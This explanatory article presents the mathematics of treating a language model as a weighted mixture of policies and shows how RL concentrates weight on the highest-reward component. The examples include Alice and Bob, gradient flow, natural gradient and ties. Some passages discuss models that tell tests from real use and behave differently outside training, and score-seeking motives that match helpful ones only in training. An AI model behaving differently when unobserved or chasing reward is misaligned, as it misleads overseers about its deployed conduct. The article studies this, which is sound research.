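# How reinforcement learning selects among the policies mixed in a language model, and what the selection hides

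## What does it mean to call a language model a mixture of policies?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until the answer ends.

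Developers train such a network in stages. Pre-training adjusts it to predict a huge collection of documents, such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. A pre-trained network continues text well but doesn't work well as an assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question on a forum may be a joke or another question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the network to predict a smaller set of example replies that the developers want it to imitate. Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need example replies. The model writes its own answers to a set of tasks, a grader gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more probable.

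A model trained on the writing of very many people has many ways of responding to the same prompt, and RL may mostly change how often the model uses each one. On this account, the model is a weighted mixture of these ways of responding, called policies. RL moves weight to the policies that earn the most reward on the training tasks, regardless of how they behave on other tasks. The training score could therefore rise while the model's behaviour gets worse on tasks outside training.

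### Policies, rewards and untrained tasks

In RL, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model the action is a whole reply, so a policy gives a probability to every possible completion of each prompt. The notation π(y|x) means the probability that policy π gives to completion y on prompt x. A language model is a policy in this sense, and so is the rule "always reply with the word no", which gives that one completion a probability of 1 on every prompt. The reward R(x, y) is the grader's score for completion y on prompt x. In the simplest case it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

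The training distribution is the range of prompts on which RL rewards the model. A held-out distribution is a range of prompts on which researchers test the model but do not reward it during training. Real use resembles the held-out case, because developers cannot grade in advance everything that users will ask. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually run RL on a curated suite of tasks and expect the improvement to carry over to a broader and different range of uses, although no robust technique ensures that it will.

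The familiar kind of failure outside training comes from a lack of skill, as when a model has learned a shortcut that works only on the training tasks. But a model can also perform capably outside training while doing something its developers did not intend. This possibility is more serious if the model can tell training prompts from others, and Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that the most advanced models can often distinguish an artificial test from real use.

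### Alice and Bob

A mixture of policies is a policy that behaves as if it first drew one of several policies at random and then answered with it. In symbols:

π_w(y|x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y|x)

The policies π_1, π_2 and so on are the components of the mixture. Each component π_i has a weight w_i, the probability that the mixture uses it, and the weights add up to 1. The probability that the mixture gives a certain completion is the weighted average of the probabilities that its components give it.

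Barzdukas and colleagues built a deliberately simple example from ARC-Easy, a collection of multiple-choice school science questions. They added a line before each question that read either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", with the same questions under both tags. They then defined two components, Alice and Bob.

| Component | Question tagged A | Question tagged B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | answers correctly | refuses |
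| Bob | refuses | answers correctly |

Each reply opens with a name ("I am Alice" or "I am Bob") and ends with the letter of the chosen answer, or with a zero for a refusal. When a prompt with tag A asks for the boiling point of water, Alice gives the letter for 100 degrees and Bob gives a zero. When the prompt has tag B instead, Bob gives the letter and Alice gives the zero. Alice and Bob are both conditional policies, meaning components that behave differently on recognisably different kinds of prompt.

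If both components have perfect knowledge of school science and each has a weight of one half, the mixture answers half of the questions under either tag and refuses the rest. Raising Alice's weight to 0.9 makes the mixture answer 90% of the questions tagged A and only 10% of those tagged B, although both components know as much science as before. Because the same weight determines behaviour under both tags, any change to it that raises the score under one tag lowers the score under the other by the same amount.

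The expected reward of a component, r_i, is the average reward that component i earns on the RL training distribution. The average reward, R̄ = Σ_i w_i r_i, is what the whole mixture earns there. If every training prompt carries tag A and a correct answer earns 1, Alice's expected reward is 1, Bob's is 0, and the average reward equals Alice's weight. How Alice answers questions tagged B doesn't affect any of these values.

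SFT is a direct way to build a network that approximates such a mixture. For each question, Barzdukas and colleagues prepared four transcripts, one for every pairing of a component with a tag, and fine-tuned a small language model on all of them. Training a network to predict text pushes its probabilities toward the frequencies in that text. If half of the replies to a given prompt come from Alice and half from Bob, the network that best predicts them will reply as each of them half the time.

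### How a choice of component fits into writing token by token

The formula seems hard to apply to a language model. It describes drawing one component and then a complete answer from it, but a language model only computes probabilities for the next token and has no step that draws a component. If the model redrew the component before every token, it could write "I am Alice" and then refuse a question tagged A, which neither Alice nor Bob would do.

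Ordinary probability theory removes the difficulty. Let h be the part of the completion written so far and t a possible next token. A model behaves exactly like the mixture if it gives t the probability

P(t | x, h) = Σ_i q_i π_i(t | x, h), where q_i = w_i π_i(h|x) / Σ_j w_j π_j(h|x)

q_i is the probability that component i is generating the text, given the text so far. Before the first token, it equals the weight w_i. Each token then multiplies the odds between two components by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that token. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on evidence, with the model's own output as the evidence.

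The rule reproduces the mixture. Substituting the expression for q_i into the first formula gives the probability of the next token t as the mixture's probability for the text with t added, divided by its probability for the text without t. When these fractions are multiplied over the whole completion, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the mixture formula, Σ_i w_i π_i(y|x).

Alice and Bob are the simplest case. Both begin with "I am", so those two words leave the odds at one to one. The next token is the name, and sampling it determines which of them is speaking. Alice always writes "Alice" and Bob never does, so once "Alice" appears, the probability that Bob is speaking drops to zero, and the rest of the reply follows Alice's rule for the tag in the prompt. Components without names would take more tokens to tell apart. If one opens with "Certainly" in 80% of its replies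 and the other in 20%, that word moves even odds to four to one, and another token with the same ratio moves them to sixteen to one.

The mixture is in the model's probabilities, so it appears in the output only if the program samples from them. A program that always takes the most probable token will write "Alice" every time, even when the weights are 0.51 and 0.49.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested whether a trained network carries out this kind of inference, using an imaginary encyclopedia. Each article had one author, who belonged to one of three equally common types. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed another set, and some believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long, with no indication of who wrote what. Of the articles the network then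 generated, 31% fitted an author of the first type, 33% fitted one of the second, and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything, which is close to the equal split in the training data. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Andreas also steered the network by setting its starting state to the average for articles of the first type, after which it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

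Andreas acknowledges that the encyclopedia is a toy example. Real models sometimes contradict themselves within a few sentences, which they wouldn't do if they cleanly inferred the author. Still, the experiment shows how a network trained only to predict the next token in a mixed body of text can come to behave like a mixture. It starts generating with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and acquires one as the sampled tokens accumulate.

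### Where the idea comes from

Before this mathematics was applied to RL, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used it in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In their account, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography. The examples in a prompt make one concept far more probable than the others, and the model's continuation follows that concept. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the same next-token formula for hidden variables in general, such as a style of writing or the parameters of a regression problem.

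In 2022, the writer Janus described pre-trained models, in essays, as simulators of many characters, and Andreas argued that a model trained on many people's documents can imitate individual authors without being any one of them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) expressed this idea as the formula above in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write the model's distribution over text as P = Σ_i w_i P_i, where each P_i could be the language of one source of training data, and then group the components into a badly behaved part with weight α and a well-behaved part with weight 1 − α. They were studying what prompts can elicit from a model after training has ended.

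The application to further training became clearer in 2026. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. In this model, each training example counts as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, so characters who would have given that reply gain probability and the others lose it. Barzdukas and colleagues leave out the psychology and give Alice only a rule about two tags. They ask what RL does to the weights, and they present the mechanism as a special case of Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's 2025 account of behavioural selection in AI training.

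The research group Geodesic used the same mixture in a 2026 post on a toy model of RL, with motives as the components. One motive might be to help the user and another to get a high score. These motives can lead to the same actions in training but different actions outside it. Lennie Wells worked on both this post and the Alice and Bob paper, so the idea was not developed independently in each.

### What the formula assumes

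Calling a model a mixture of policies means very little without two assumptions. One is that the components are fixed, so training changes the weights w_i but leaves each π_i as it was. Barzdukas and colleagues call this policy selection. If RL on questions tagged A also taught Alice some chemistry, π_Alice would have changed, and the weights alone would no longer describe the effect of training. Even closely related ideas do not assume that the components are fixed. Marks and colleagues expressly allow for new abilities, such as using the special syntax with which their company's models call software tools, which no character in the pre-training data could have known.

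The other assumption is that the weights w_i do not depend on the prompt x. This is plainly false of ordinary language models in general. Wolf and colleagues apply their mixture to the whole text, including the prompt, so the words of the prompt shift the odds between components just as the words of the reply do. A prompt that opened with "Bob, could you take this one?" should favour Bob. In the Alice and Bob construction the assumption is reasonable at the outset, because the two components have equally many training transcripts under each tag, so the tag carries no information about who will reply.

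Much depends on whether the assumption of shared weights stays reasonable during RL. If each tag had its own pair of weights, training on tag A could raise Alice's weight there without changing the weights under tag B, and the model would still answer half of the questions tagged B. With shared weights, training on prompts that earn reward also affects behaviour on prompts that do not. Any behaviour that depends on the prompt must then come from within the components, not from the choice between them.

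Alice and Bob share one network, and "Alice" is a name for a pattern in its completions, so the network need not contain a separate module for each of them. Wolf and colleagues say that there is no natural way to extract the true components from a language model. In their experiments they used stand-ins, such as a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. The 98% classifier in the encyclopedia experiment shows that a network can hold information about which author it is imitating, but the classifier reads this from a shared internal state, so it doesn't show that each author has a separate part of the network.

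The probabilities alone do not determine what the components are. The half-and-half mixture of Alice and Bob can also be described as an equal mixture of two other policies, Helper and Refuser. Helper always answers correctly, and signs as Alice under tag A and as Bob under tag B. Refuser always refuses, and signs as Bob under tag A and as Alice under tag B. Both mixtures give every completion exactly the same probability, so no test of the model's replies to these prompts could distinguish the two descriptions. But they imply different results from training. If the components are Alice and Bob, rewarding correct answers under tag A favours Alice, which ruins performance under tag B. If they are Helper and Refuser, the same reward favours Helper, which improves performance under tag B.

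Only further training can decide between them, and when Barzdukas and colleagues ran it, their model moved toward "Alice". A plausible guess is that the network uses much the same computation to choose a name under both tags, so training that pushes it toward "Alice" under one tag also does so under the other. That would be a fact about the network that the mixture formula assumes.

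## Why does reinforcement learning shift weight to the component with the highest expected reward?

If the components stay fixed and the weights don't depend on the prompt, RL can change only the weights, and a few lines of calculus show in which direction. Barzdukas and colleagues present this calculation as a "sanity check" on the idea of policy selection. In their idealised setting, all the weight ends up on the components that earn the most reward in training, although the last part of the shift can be very slow.

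### One number per component

RL tries to raise the average reward R̄. Treated as a function of the weights, this objective is

J = Σ_i w_i r_i

The sum takes this form because w_i is the same for every prompt. A component is a rule covering every possible prompt, but its behavior affects J only through r_i, which is an average over training prompts alone. Two components with the same r_i therefore contribute to J in the same way, even if one of them refuses every question outside training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) similarly gives each motive two lists of action probabilities, one for training and one for use elsewhere. The training list is combined with the rewards to give the motive's "effective reward", and the other list does not appear in the update.

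The weights themselves are awkward to adjust directly, because they must stay positive and add up to 1. The softmax gets around this. Each component has a logit η_i, which can be any number, and

w_i = exp(η_i) / Z, where Z = Σ_j exp(η_j)

The weights depend only on differences between logits, since w_i / w_j = exp(η_i − η_j), so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A weight can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it while the logits are finite.

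### The gradient

Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to the derivative of J with respect to it. Raising η_i slightly increases w_i at the rate w_i(1 − w_i) and decreases every other weight w_j at the rate w_i w_j, so component i takes weight from the others in proportion to what they have. The effect on J is therefore

∂J/∂η_i = w_i(1 − w_i) r_i − Σ_{j≠i} w_i w_j r_j = w_i (r_i − R̄)

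Under gradient flow, which is gradient ascent in continuous time with exact gradients, each logit changes at just this rate:

dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄)

The formula predates its use for mixtures of policies. It is the standard gradient for a multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly from a fixed set of actions ("arms", after slot machines) with different average rewards. Here, each component is an arm, and drawing a component corresponds to pulling that arm. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) states the formula with the probability of an action in place of w_i, and *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) uses the same flow.

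The factor r_i − R̄ is the component's advantage, its expected reward minus the mixture's current average. The component's logit rises if the advantage is positive and falls if it is negative. The other factor, w_i, is how often the mixture uses the component. RL trains the model on its own replies, so the logit of a rarely used component changes slowly, however high its expected reward.

It may seem odd that training can credit a component at all, since the grader sees only a completion and a score. The credit comes through q_i, the probability that component i wrote the completion, now taken over the whole reply. When the model samples a completion with reward R, differentiating the logarithm of the mixture formula gives a push on logit i of

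(R − R̄)(q_i − w_i)

A good reply raises the logits of the components that probably produced it. Averaged over many samples, the gradient on component i's logit is w_i(r_i − R̄). The w_i r_i term comes from averaging q_i R over the mixture's completions, where q_i is the probability that component i produced the reply, because q_i π_w(y|x) equals w_i π_i(y|x).

For Alice and Bob, the name shows who wrote the reply, so q_i is always 0 or 1. Suppose both know all the answers, training uses only tag A, and Alice has a weight of 0.9. The average reward is then also 0.9. Nine replies in ten come from Alice, and each pushes Alice's logit up by only (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.9) = 0.01. The tenth is a refusal by Bob, which pushes Alice's logit up by (0 − 0.9)(0 − 0.9) = 0.81. The average push over all replies is 0.09, which matches the formula, and nine tenths of it comes from Bob's refusals.

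The average reward R̄ also changes during training, so a component's logit can rise at first and fall later. Take three components with expected rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 and weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. R̄ is 0.28, well below the middle component's reward, so that component's logit rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.096. The best component's logit rises more slowly, at 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072, because its weight is smaller. But gradient ascent keeps increasing R̄, and once R̄ passes 0.6, the middle component's logit starts to fall. A bad starting mixture can therefore delay the best component's dominance for a long time.

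### Why the best component takes everything

Barzdukas and colleagues state the long-run outcome, concentration, as the first part of their Proposition 2.1. Let r* be the highest expected reward of any component. If the expected rewards are not all equal, then under gradient flow the weight w_i(t) of every component with r_i < r* goes to 0 as t → ∞.

J is a weighted average, so it can't exceed r*, and it equals r* only when all the weight is on components that earn r*. Nothing in J rewards keeping a spread of components. We still need to prove that gradient ascent reaches this maximum. The factor w_i makes the updates shrink as weights become extreme, so training could conceivably stall on the wrong component or become too slow to ever finish. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) points out that any nearly deterministic softmax policy has a gradient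 close to zero, whether the policy is good or bad, so a small gradient is no evidence that training is near the best solution.

The proof by Barzdukas and colleagues rests on a change of variables. In place of the logits, they follow the reciprocals

v_i = exp(−η_i)

A large v_i means a small weight, since w_i = 1/(v_i Z). Differentiating and substituting gives

dv_i/dt = −v_i w_i (r_i − R̄) = −(r_i − R̄)/Z

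The troublesome factor w_i has cancelled. Z and R̄ are the same for every component, so subtracting the equations for two components removes R̄ as well, and integrating over time leaves

D(t) = D(0) + (r_i − r_j) I(t), where D = v_j − v_i and I(t) is the integral of 1/Z from 0 to t

So the difference between two reciprocals depends only on its initial value, the reward gap, and a clock I(t) that all components share.

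Let i be a best component and j a worse one. Because r_i − r_j is positive, v_j − v_i increases as the clock runs. But v_i never increases, because a best component is never below average. So if I(t) grows without limit, v_j must too. The ratio of the weights, w_j / w_i = v_i / v_j, then goes to zero, and so does w_j.

The harder part is showing that I(t), the integral of 1/Z, grows without bound. Z grows as the winning logit climbs, and if it grew like t², for example, I(t) would level off. Barzdukas and colleagues rule this out by contradiction. If I(t) levelled off, every v_i would settle at a finite limit. These limits could not all be positive, because the logits would then come to rest with every weight above zero, which requires r_i = R̄ for every component, and the rewards are not all equal. So at least one v_i would have to shrink to zero.

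Such a v_i cannot shrink quickly enough, though. Among the components whose reciprocals vanish, take the one with the lowest reward and write u for its reciprocal. Its rate of change can be written as

du/dt = (1/Z²) Σ_k (r_k − r_u)/v_k

where r_u is that component's reward. Only components with lower rewards than r_u contribute negative terms, and their reciprocals do not vanish, so the negative part of the sum stays bounded. Since Z is at least 1/u, it follows that u shrinks no faster than K u² for some constant K. A quantity that shrinks at exactly that rate follows 1/(Kt + constant), so u falls no faster than about 1/(Kt). The other vanishing reciprocals are never smaller than u, by the difference formula. Z therefore grows at most in proportion to t, 1/Z falls no faster than a constant over t, and the integral of such a function grows like a logarithm, without limit. That contradicts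 the assumption that I(t) levelled off.

Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that this half of the proposition was already known in a more general form. Agarwal and colleagues were the first to prove that plain gradient ascent with a softmax policy reaches the best possible reward, both for bandits and for tasks with many states. They gave no rate, but suspected that the time needed could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Mei and colleagues then proved a rate, discussed in the next part of this section. Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, had given a short proof of the same kind of rate for the continuous-time bandit. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove convergence to the best arm for a continuous-time model with noise, at any constant learning rate.

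Under the ordinary objective, the component with the highest expected reward eventually receives all the weight if training lasts long enough, however small its advantage. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* criticizes PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, for this behavior. In its example, pizza and cookies have only slightly different rewards, but PPO keeps increasing the logit of the better one indefinitely. The post proposes a different update that stops at a mixture of 27% pizza and 73% cookies.

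This shift in weight can make behaviour outside training much worse. As before, Alice answers every question tagged A correctly and refuses every question tagged B. A second component, Carol, answers 90% of questions correctly under either tag. With equal weights, the mixture scores 95% under tag A and 45% under tag B. Training on tag A alone gives Alice an expected reward of 1 and Carol 0.9, so the weight shifts to Alice. Once Alice has all the weight, the score under tag A has risen to 100% and the score under tag B has fallen to zero. Carol is the better component if users will ask both kinds of question, but r_i doesn't include Carol's answers under tag B because training used only tag A.

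The proposition requires each component to have its own logit. In a neural network, the quantities that act as logits depend on shared parameters, so raising one may change others. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can prevent training from finding the best action, even with exact gradients. In one example, a bandit has four actions with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and all their logits depend on the same two parameters. Gradient ascent reached the best action from every starting point in one version. When the features of the second- and third-best actions were swapped, training from some starting points got stuck on a plateau with a reward of 8. In the first version, some setting of the parameters ranks the logits in the same order as the rewards, and in the second none does. Lin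 and colleagues call preserving this order a key requirement for guaranteeing that the best action wins, but it isn't sufficient alone. In another of their examples, the features can reproduce three different rewards exactly, and training still misses the best action from some starting points. It is hard to say whether the components of a language model meet conditions of this kind, since nobody has a list of the components or their features.

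### How long suppression takes

Two components are enough to see the speed. Suppose Alice now gets 60% of the questions tagged A right, Bob still refuses them all, and both start with a weight of one half. The reward gap is 0.6. Let L = η_Alice − η_Bob be the log-odds in Alice's favour. Alice's advantage is 0.6 w_Bob and Bob's is −0.6 w_Alice, so the two logits move apart at equal speeds and

dL/dt = 1.2 w_Alice w_Bob = 1.2 / (exp(L) + exp(−L) + 2)

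Multiplying both sides by the denominator and integrating from L = 0 gives

exp(L) − exp(−L) + 2L = 1.2t

Alice reaches 90% when the odds are nine to one. Then exp(L) = 9 and L ≈ 2.197, so the left side is about 13.3 and t ≈ 11. Reaching 99% takes t ≈ 90, and 99.9% takes t ≈ 844. Here t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, in a model where updates act directly on the logits, so these figures do not translate into steps of a real training run. The ratios between them are more informative, since each further tenfold cut in Bob's weight makes t roughly ten times as large.

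Both factors in the gradient contribute to the slowdown. When Alice has 99% of the weight, her own results make up almost all of the average, so she is barely above it. Bob is far below average but almost never replies. Each logit therefore moves at a rate of about 0.006, compared with 0.15 at the start. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) describes the same effect, in which updates to an arm's logit become negligible once that logit is very negative.

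For large t, exp(L) dominates the left side of the equation, so Bob's weight is approximately 1/(1.2t). At t = 844 this gives just under 0.1%, as expected. The clock I(t) from the proof also grows slowly here, roughly with the square root of t, but without bound. It is about 4.4 when Alice reaches 90%, 16 at 99% and 53 at 99.9%.

Mei and colleagues prove that decay of this kind is general. Write δ = r* − R̄ for the shortfall, the average reward still missing, and suppose for simplicity that one component is best. Under gradient flow, J rises at a rate equal to the sum of the squared derivatives. The best component's derivative is its weight times δ. If its weight never drops below some positive number c, the shortfall must therefore shrink at a rate of at least c²δ², which implies

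δ ≤ 1/(c²t)

The shortfall is O(1/t). Mei and colleagues work with separate steps instead of continuous time, and show that c is above zero for any starting point. They also prove that this method can't achieve a better rate, because after enough steps t, with a learning rate of at most 1, the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap in reward between the best and second-best actions. When K actions start out equally likely and the learning rate is 2/5, their upper bound on the shortfall is 5K²/t.

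These bounds are loose. At a learning rate of 2/5, the shortfall for Alice and Bob after t steps is about 1.25/t, which lies between the bounds of 0.06/t and 20/t.

In the two-component case, the shortfall late in training is about the same whatever the reward gap g. The worse component's weight falls as about 1/(2gt), and multiplying that by g gives a shortfall of about 1/(2t). A mixture with a gap of 0.06 is therefore about as close to its best score as one with a gap of 0.6, although its worse component has about ten times as much weight left. A score that has nearly stopped rising is a poor guide to how much weight remains on a component that is only slightly worse in training but may behave very differently elsewhere.

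### The natural gradient and the replicator equation

The slow tail comes from measuring steps in logits. Moving the log-odds for a component from 0 to −1 cuts its probability from 50% to 27%, while moving them from −5 to −6 cuts it from 0.7% to 0.2%. The two steps are the same size in ordinary gradient ascent, although the second hardly changes what the model does.

The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities. It uses the Fisher information matrix F, which for softmax weights has w_i(1 − w_i) on the diagonal and −w_i w_j elsewhere. These are the same derivatives that appeared in the calculation of the gradient, so the ordinary gradient is F multiplied by the list of rewards r. The natural gradient multiplies this by the inverse of F, and the two cancel:

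dη_i/dt = r_i

(Strictly, F has no inverse, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the weights unchanged. The cancellation holds up to such a constant, which has no effect.) Each logit now rises at a steady rate equal to its component's expected reward, however rarely the mixture uses it. The weights follow directly:

w_i(t) = w_i(0) exp(r_i t) / Σ_j w_j(0) exp(r_j t)

Differentiating this gives

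dw_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄)

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, which studies how the mix of strategies in a population changes as successful ones spread. If w_i is type i's share of a population and r_i is its reproduction rate, the share grows when r_i is above the population average. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) lists two other interpretations of the shares, as the mix of strategies in play or as an agent's beliefs about competing hypotheses. The solution above has the same form as Bayes' rule, with w_i(0) as the prior and exp(r_i t) in place of the likelihood, but reward is not evidence that a hypothesis is true.

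The right-hand side of the replicator equation is identical to the formula for the ordinary gradient, which is easy to misread. In the ordinary case w_i(r_i − R̄) is the speed of the logit, and in the replicator equation it is the speed of the weight. Converting the ordinary flow to weights gives

dw_i/dt = w_i [w_i (r_i − R̄) − Σ_k w_k² (r_k − R̄)]

with an extra factor of the weight inside the brackets. Barzdukas and colleagues describe the ordinary flow as a "warped" replicator equation.

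For Alice and Bob with a gap of 0.6, the natural gradient gives L = 0.6t. The times compare as follows.

| Alice's weight | Time with the ordinary gradient | Time with the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 3.7 |
| 99% | 90 | 7.7 |
| 99.9% | 844 | 11.5 |
| 99.99% | 8,348 | 15.4 |

Under the natural gradient, Bob's weight falls tenfold about every 3.8 units of time. By t = 100 it is around 10⁻²⁶, so no realistic number of samples would include a reply from Bob. Under the ordinary gradient, Bob's weight at t = 100 is still 0.9%, or roughly one reply in 110.

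In this case, a worse component's weight shrinks exponentially relative to the best one's, so it is simple to prove that the weight concentrates on the best component. Agarwal and colleagues studied the version with separate steps, in which each update multiplies an action's probability by exp(learning rate × advantage) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the classical multiplicative weights algorithm. They show that for a bandit that starts with equally likely actions, and with a large enough learning rate, the algorithm comes within ε of the best reward in at most 2/ε steps, however many actions there are.

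*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) showed that the extra factor increases regret when rewards change during training. Regret is the difference between the learner's total score and that of the best single choice. The experiment used matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Regret stayed nearly constant however long the game lasted with Hedge, a multiplicative weights method, but grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds with the ordinary softmax gradient. When the game included a third option that always loses, the softmax gradient's regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds.

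The formula w_i(r_i − R̄) explains the slow recovery. When the opponent switches to tails, the learner is playing heads almost every time and losing, so the average reward is close to −1. The reward for heads is then only slightly below average, so its logit barely falls. The reward for tails is far above average, but the learner almost never plays it, so its logit barely rises.

The algorithm determines which flow is closer to the training of language models. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the group's average. It models answers as belonging to a few types and finds that plain GRPO without noise follows the ordinary softmax flow. A version that also penalizes each update for how far it moves the probabilities follows the replicator equation when the steps are small. This penalty applies to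 each update separately, unlike a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can change where training ends. Agarwal and colleagues similarly note that TRPO, an older algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy, is close to the natural gradient for small steps.

Neither flow exactly describes a network with billions of shared parameters, and their speeds differ so much that the toy model can't predict how much weight a losing component keeps after a given amount of training. The two flows agree on which component wins whenever one has a higher expected reward than all the others. If several tie for the highest expected reward, the natural gradient preserves the ratios between their weights, but the ordinary gradient does not.

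## What happens when two components earn the same reward?

Two components earn the same reward if the grade doesn't depend on the differences between them. Geodesic gives the example of a model that completes a coding task while feeling happy or while feeling distressed. The tests pass in both cases, so both earn the same reward. Two components that differ only outside training also tie. Other exact ties are rare, since two averages over thousands of training prompts will hardly ever agree to the last decimal.

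Gradient flow changes how the mixture divides its weight between tied components, even though the objective, the average reward R̄, is the same for every division.

### The heavier component pulls ahead

The second part of Proposition 2.1, amplification, concerns components that share the highest expected reward r*. Suppose i and j both earn r*, some other component earns less, and i starts with more weight than j, so w_i(0) > w_j(0). Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio w_i(t)/w_j(t) then strictly increases throughout training.

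The reciprocals v_i = exp(−η_i) from the proof of concentration make this proof short. With no gap between the two rewards, the difference v_j − v_i keeps its starting value c, which is positive because the heavier component has the smaller reciprocal. Therefore

w_i / w_j = v_j / v_i = 1 + c / v_i

As long as an inferior component has any weight, R̄ is below r*, so a best component is above average and its reciprocal keeps falling. The term c/v_i therefore keeps growing. The difference between the two reciprocals stays fixed as they fall, so their ratio rises. It is 1.5 when they are 2 and 3, and 11 when they are 0.1 and 1.1.

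Geodesic published a more elementary proof, which also makes the cause easier to see. Subtracting the speeds of the two logits gives

d/dt log(w_i / w_j) = (w_i − w_j)(r* − R̄)

Both factors are positive while i is ahead, so its lead keeps growing. The tied components have the same advantage, r* − R̄, but the mixture uses i more often, so i's logit rises faster. If every component earned r*, this advantage would be zero and the logits would not move.

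Barzdukas and colleagues believe that the amplification result is new, but two months earlier, in May 2026, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derived almost the same expression for GRPO, with two correct answers to one prompt in place of two components. In its theorem, the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities grows at each step, on average, by the product of the learning rate, the number of samples, the difference between the two probabilities, and A⁺, the advantage that all correct answers share. The paper adds that the drift speeds up as the gap widens.

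That last claim holds only while the advantage A⁺ is constant. GRPO computes A⁺ by subtracting the group's average score from 1 and dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. If a fraction p of the answers is correct, A⁺ is about √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 at 50% accuracy and 0.1 at 99%. As accuracy rises, the shrinking advantage therefore works against the growing gap between the answers.

### Does the heavier component take everything?

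A ratio can increase forever and still approach a finite limit, for instance by rising from 3 toward 5. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how the tied components eventually divide the weight. Earlier researchers gave the question little attention because they usually aimed to prove that the reward reaches its maximum, and the division doesn't affect the reward. Mei and colleagues, for example, assume a single best action for simplicity.

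A short argument settles the question for gradient flow. Add up the speeds of all the logits:

Σ_i w_i (r_i − R̄) = R̄ − R̄ = 0

So the sum of the logits never changes, and neither does the product of all the reciprocals, which is exp(−Σ_i η_i). The proof of concentration showed that the reciprocal of every inferior component grows without bound, so the product of the tied components' reciprocals must shrink to zero to keep the whole product constant. The smallest of the tied reciprocals must therefore go to zero. The others stay a fixed distance above it, so each settles at a positive number. Every ratio 1 + c/v_i between the heaviest tied component and a lighter one then grows without limit.

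The tied component that starts with the most weight thus ends with all of it. It need not be the heaviest component overall, since a component that earns less reward can start with far more weight. If two or more tied components share exactly the largest starting weight in the tied group, their reciprocals stay equal and they end with equal shares.

*Small steps no more* (2025) states in a remark that, for softmax policy gradients with exact gradients, the starting points from which the weight ends up spread over several actions form a set of measure zero. A start picked at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of them. By the argument above, these starting points are the exact ties for the lead.

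When tied components lose, their weights become more equal, so their starting weights matter much less in the long run than those of tied winners. The losers' reciprocals also stay a fixed distance apart, but both grow, so the distance matters less and the ratio of the weights approaches 1. Suppose two components with weights of 50% and 10% earn 0, and a third with the remaining 40% earns 1. By the time the winner has 93%, the losers have about 4.5% and 2.3%, so the ratio between them has fallen from five to about two. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, similarly observe that training penalises the most probable wrong answers hardest and so flattens the distribution over wrong answers.

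### A worked example

In this example, a model mixes three components. The failing component has a starting weight of 0.80 and an expected reward of 0. The leader starts at 0.15 and the rival at 0.05, and both have an expected reward of 1. Barzdukas and colleagues used these proportions in an experiment with year labels, and the leader had 81% after the first round of RL.

The two conserved quantities determine the whole path without solving the differential equations. If the logits start at the logarithms of the weights, the reciprocals start at 1.25 for the failing component, 6.67 for the leader and 20 for the rival. The rival's reciprocal stays 13.33 above the leader's, and the product of all three stays at 166.7. When the leader's reciprocal has fallen to 1.29, the rival's is 14.62 and the failing component's is 166.7/(1.29 × 14.62) ≈ 8.84. Inverting the three numbers and rescaling them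 to add up to 1 gives about 81% for the leader, 7% for the rival and 12% for the failing component.

Integrating the flow along this path supplies the times.

| Time | Failing component | Leader | Rival | Leader's weight divided by rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 3 |
| 5.3 | 36% | 55% | 9% | 6.1 |
| 10.2 | 12% | 81% | 7% | 11.3 |
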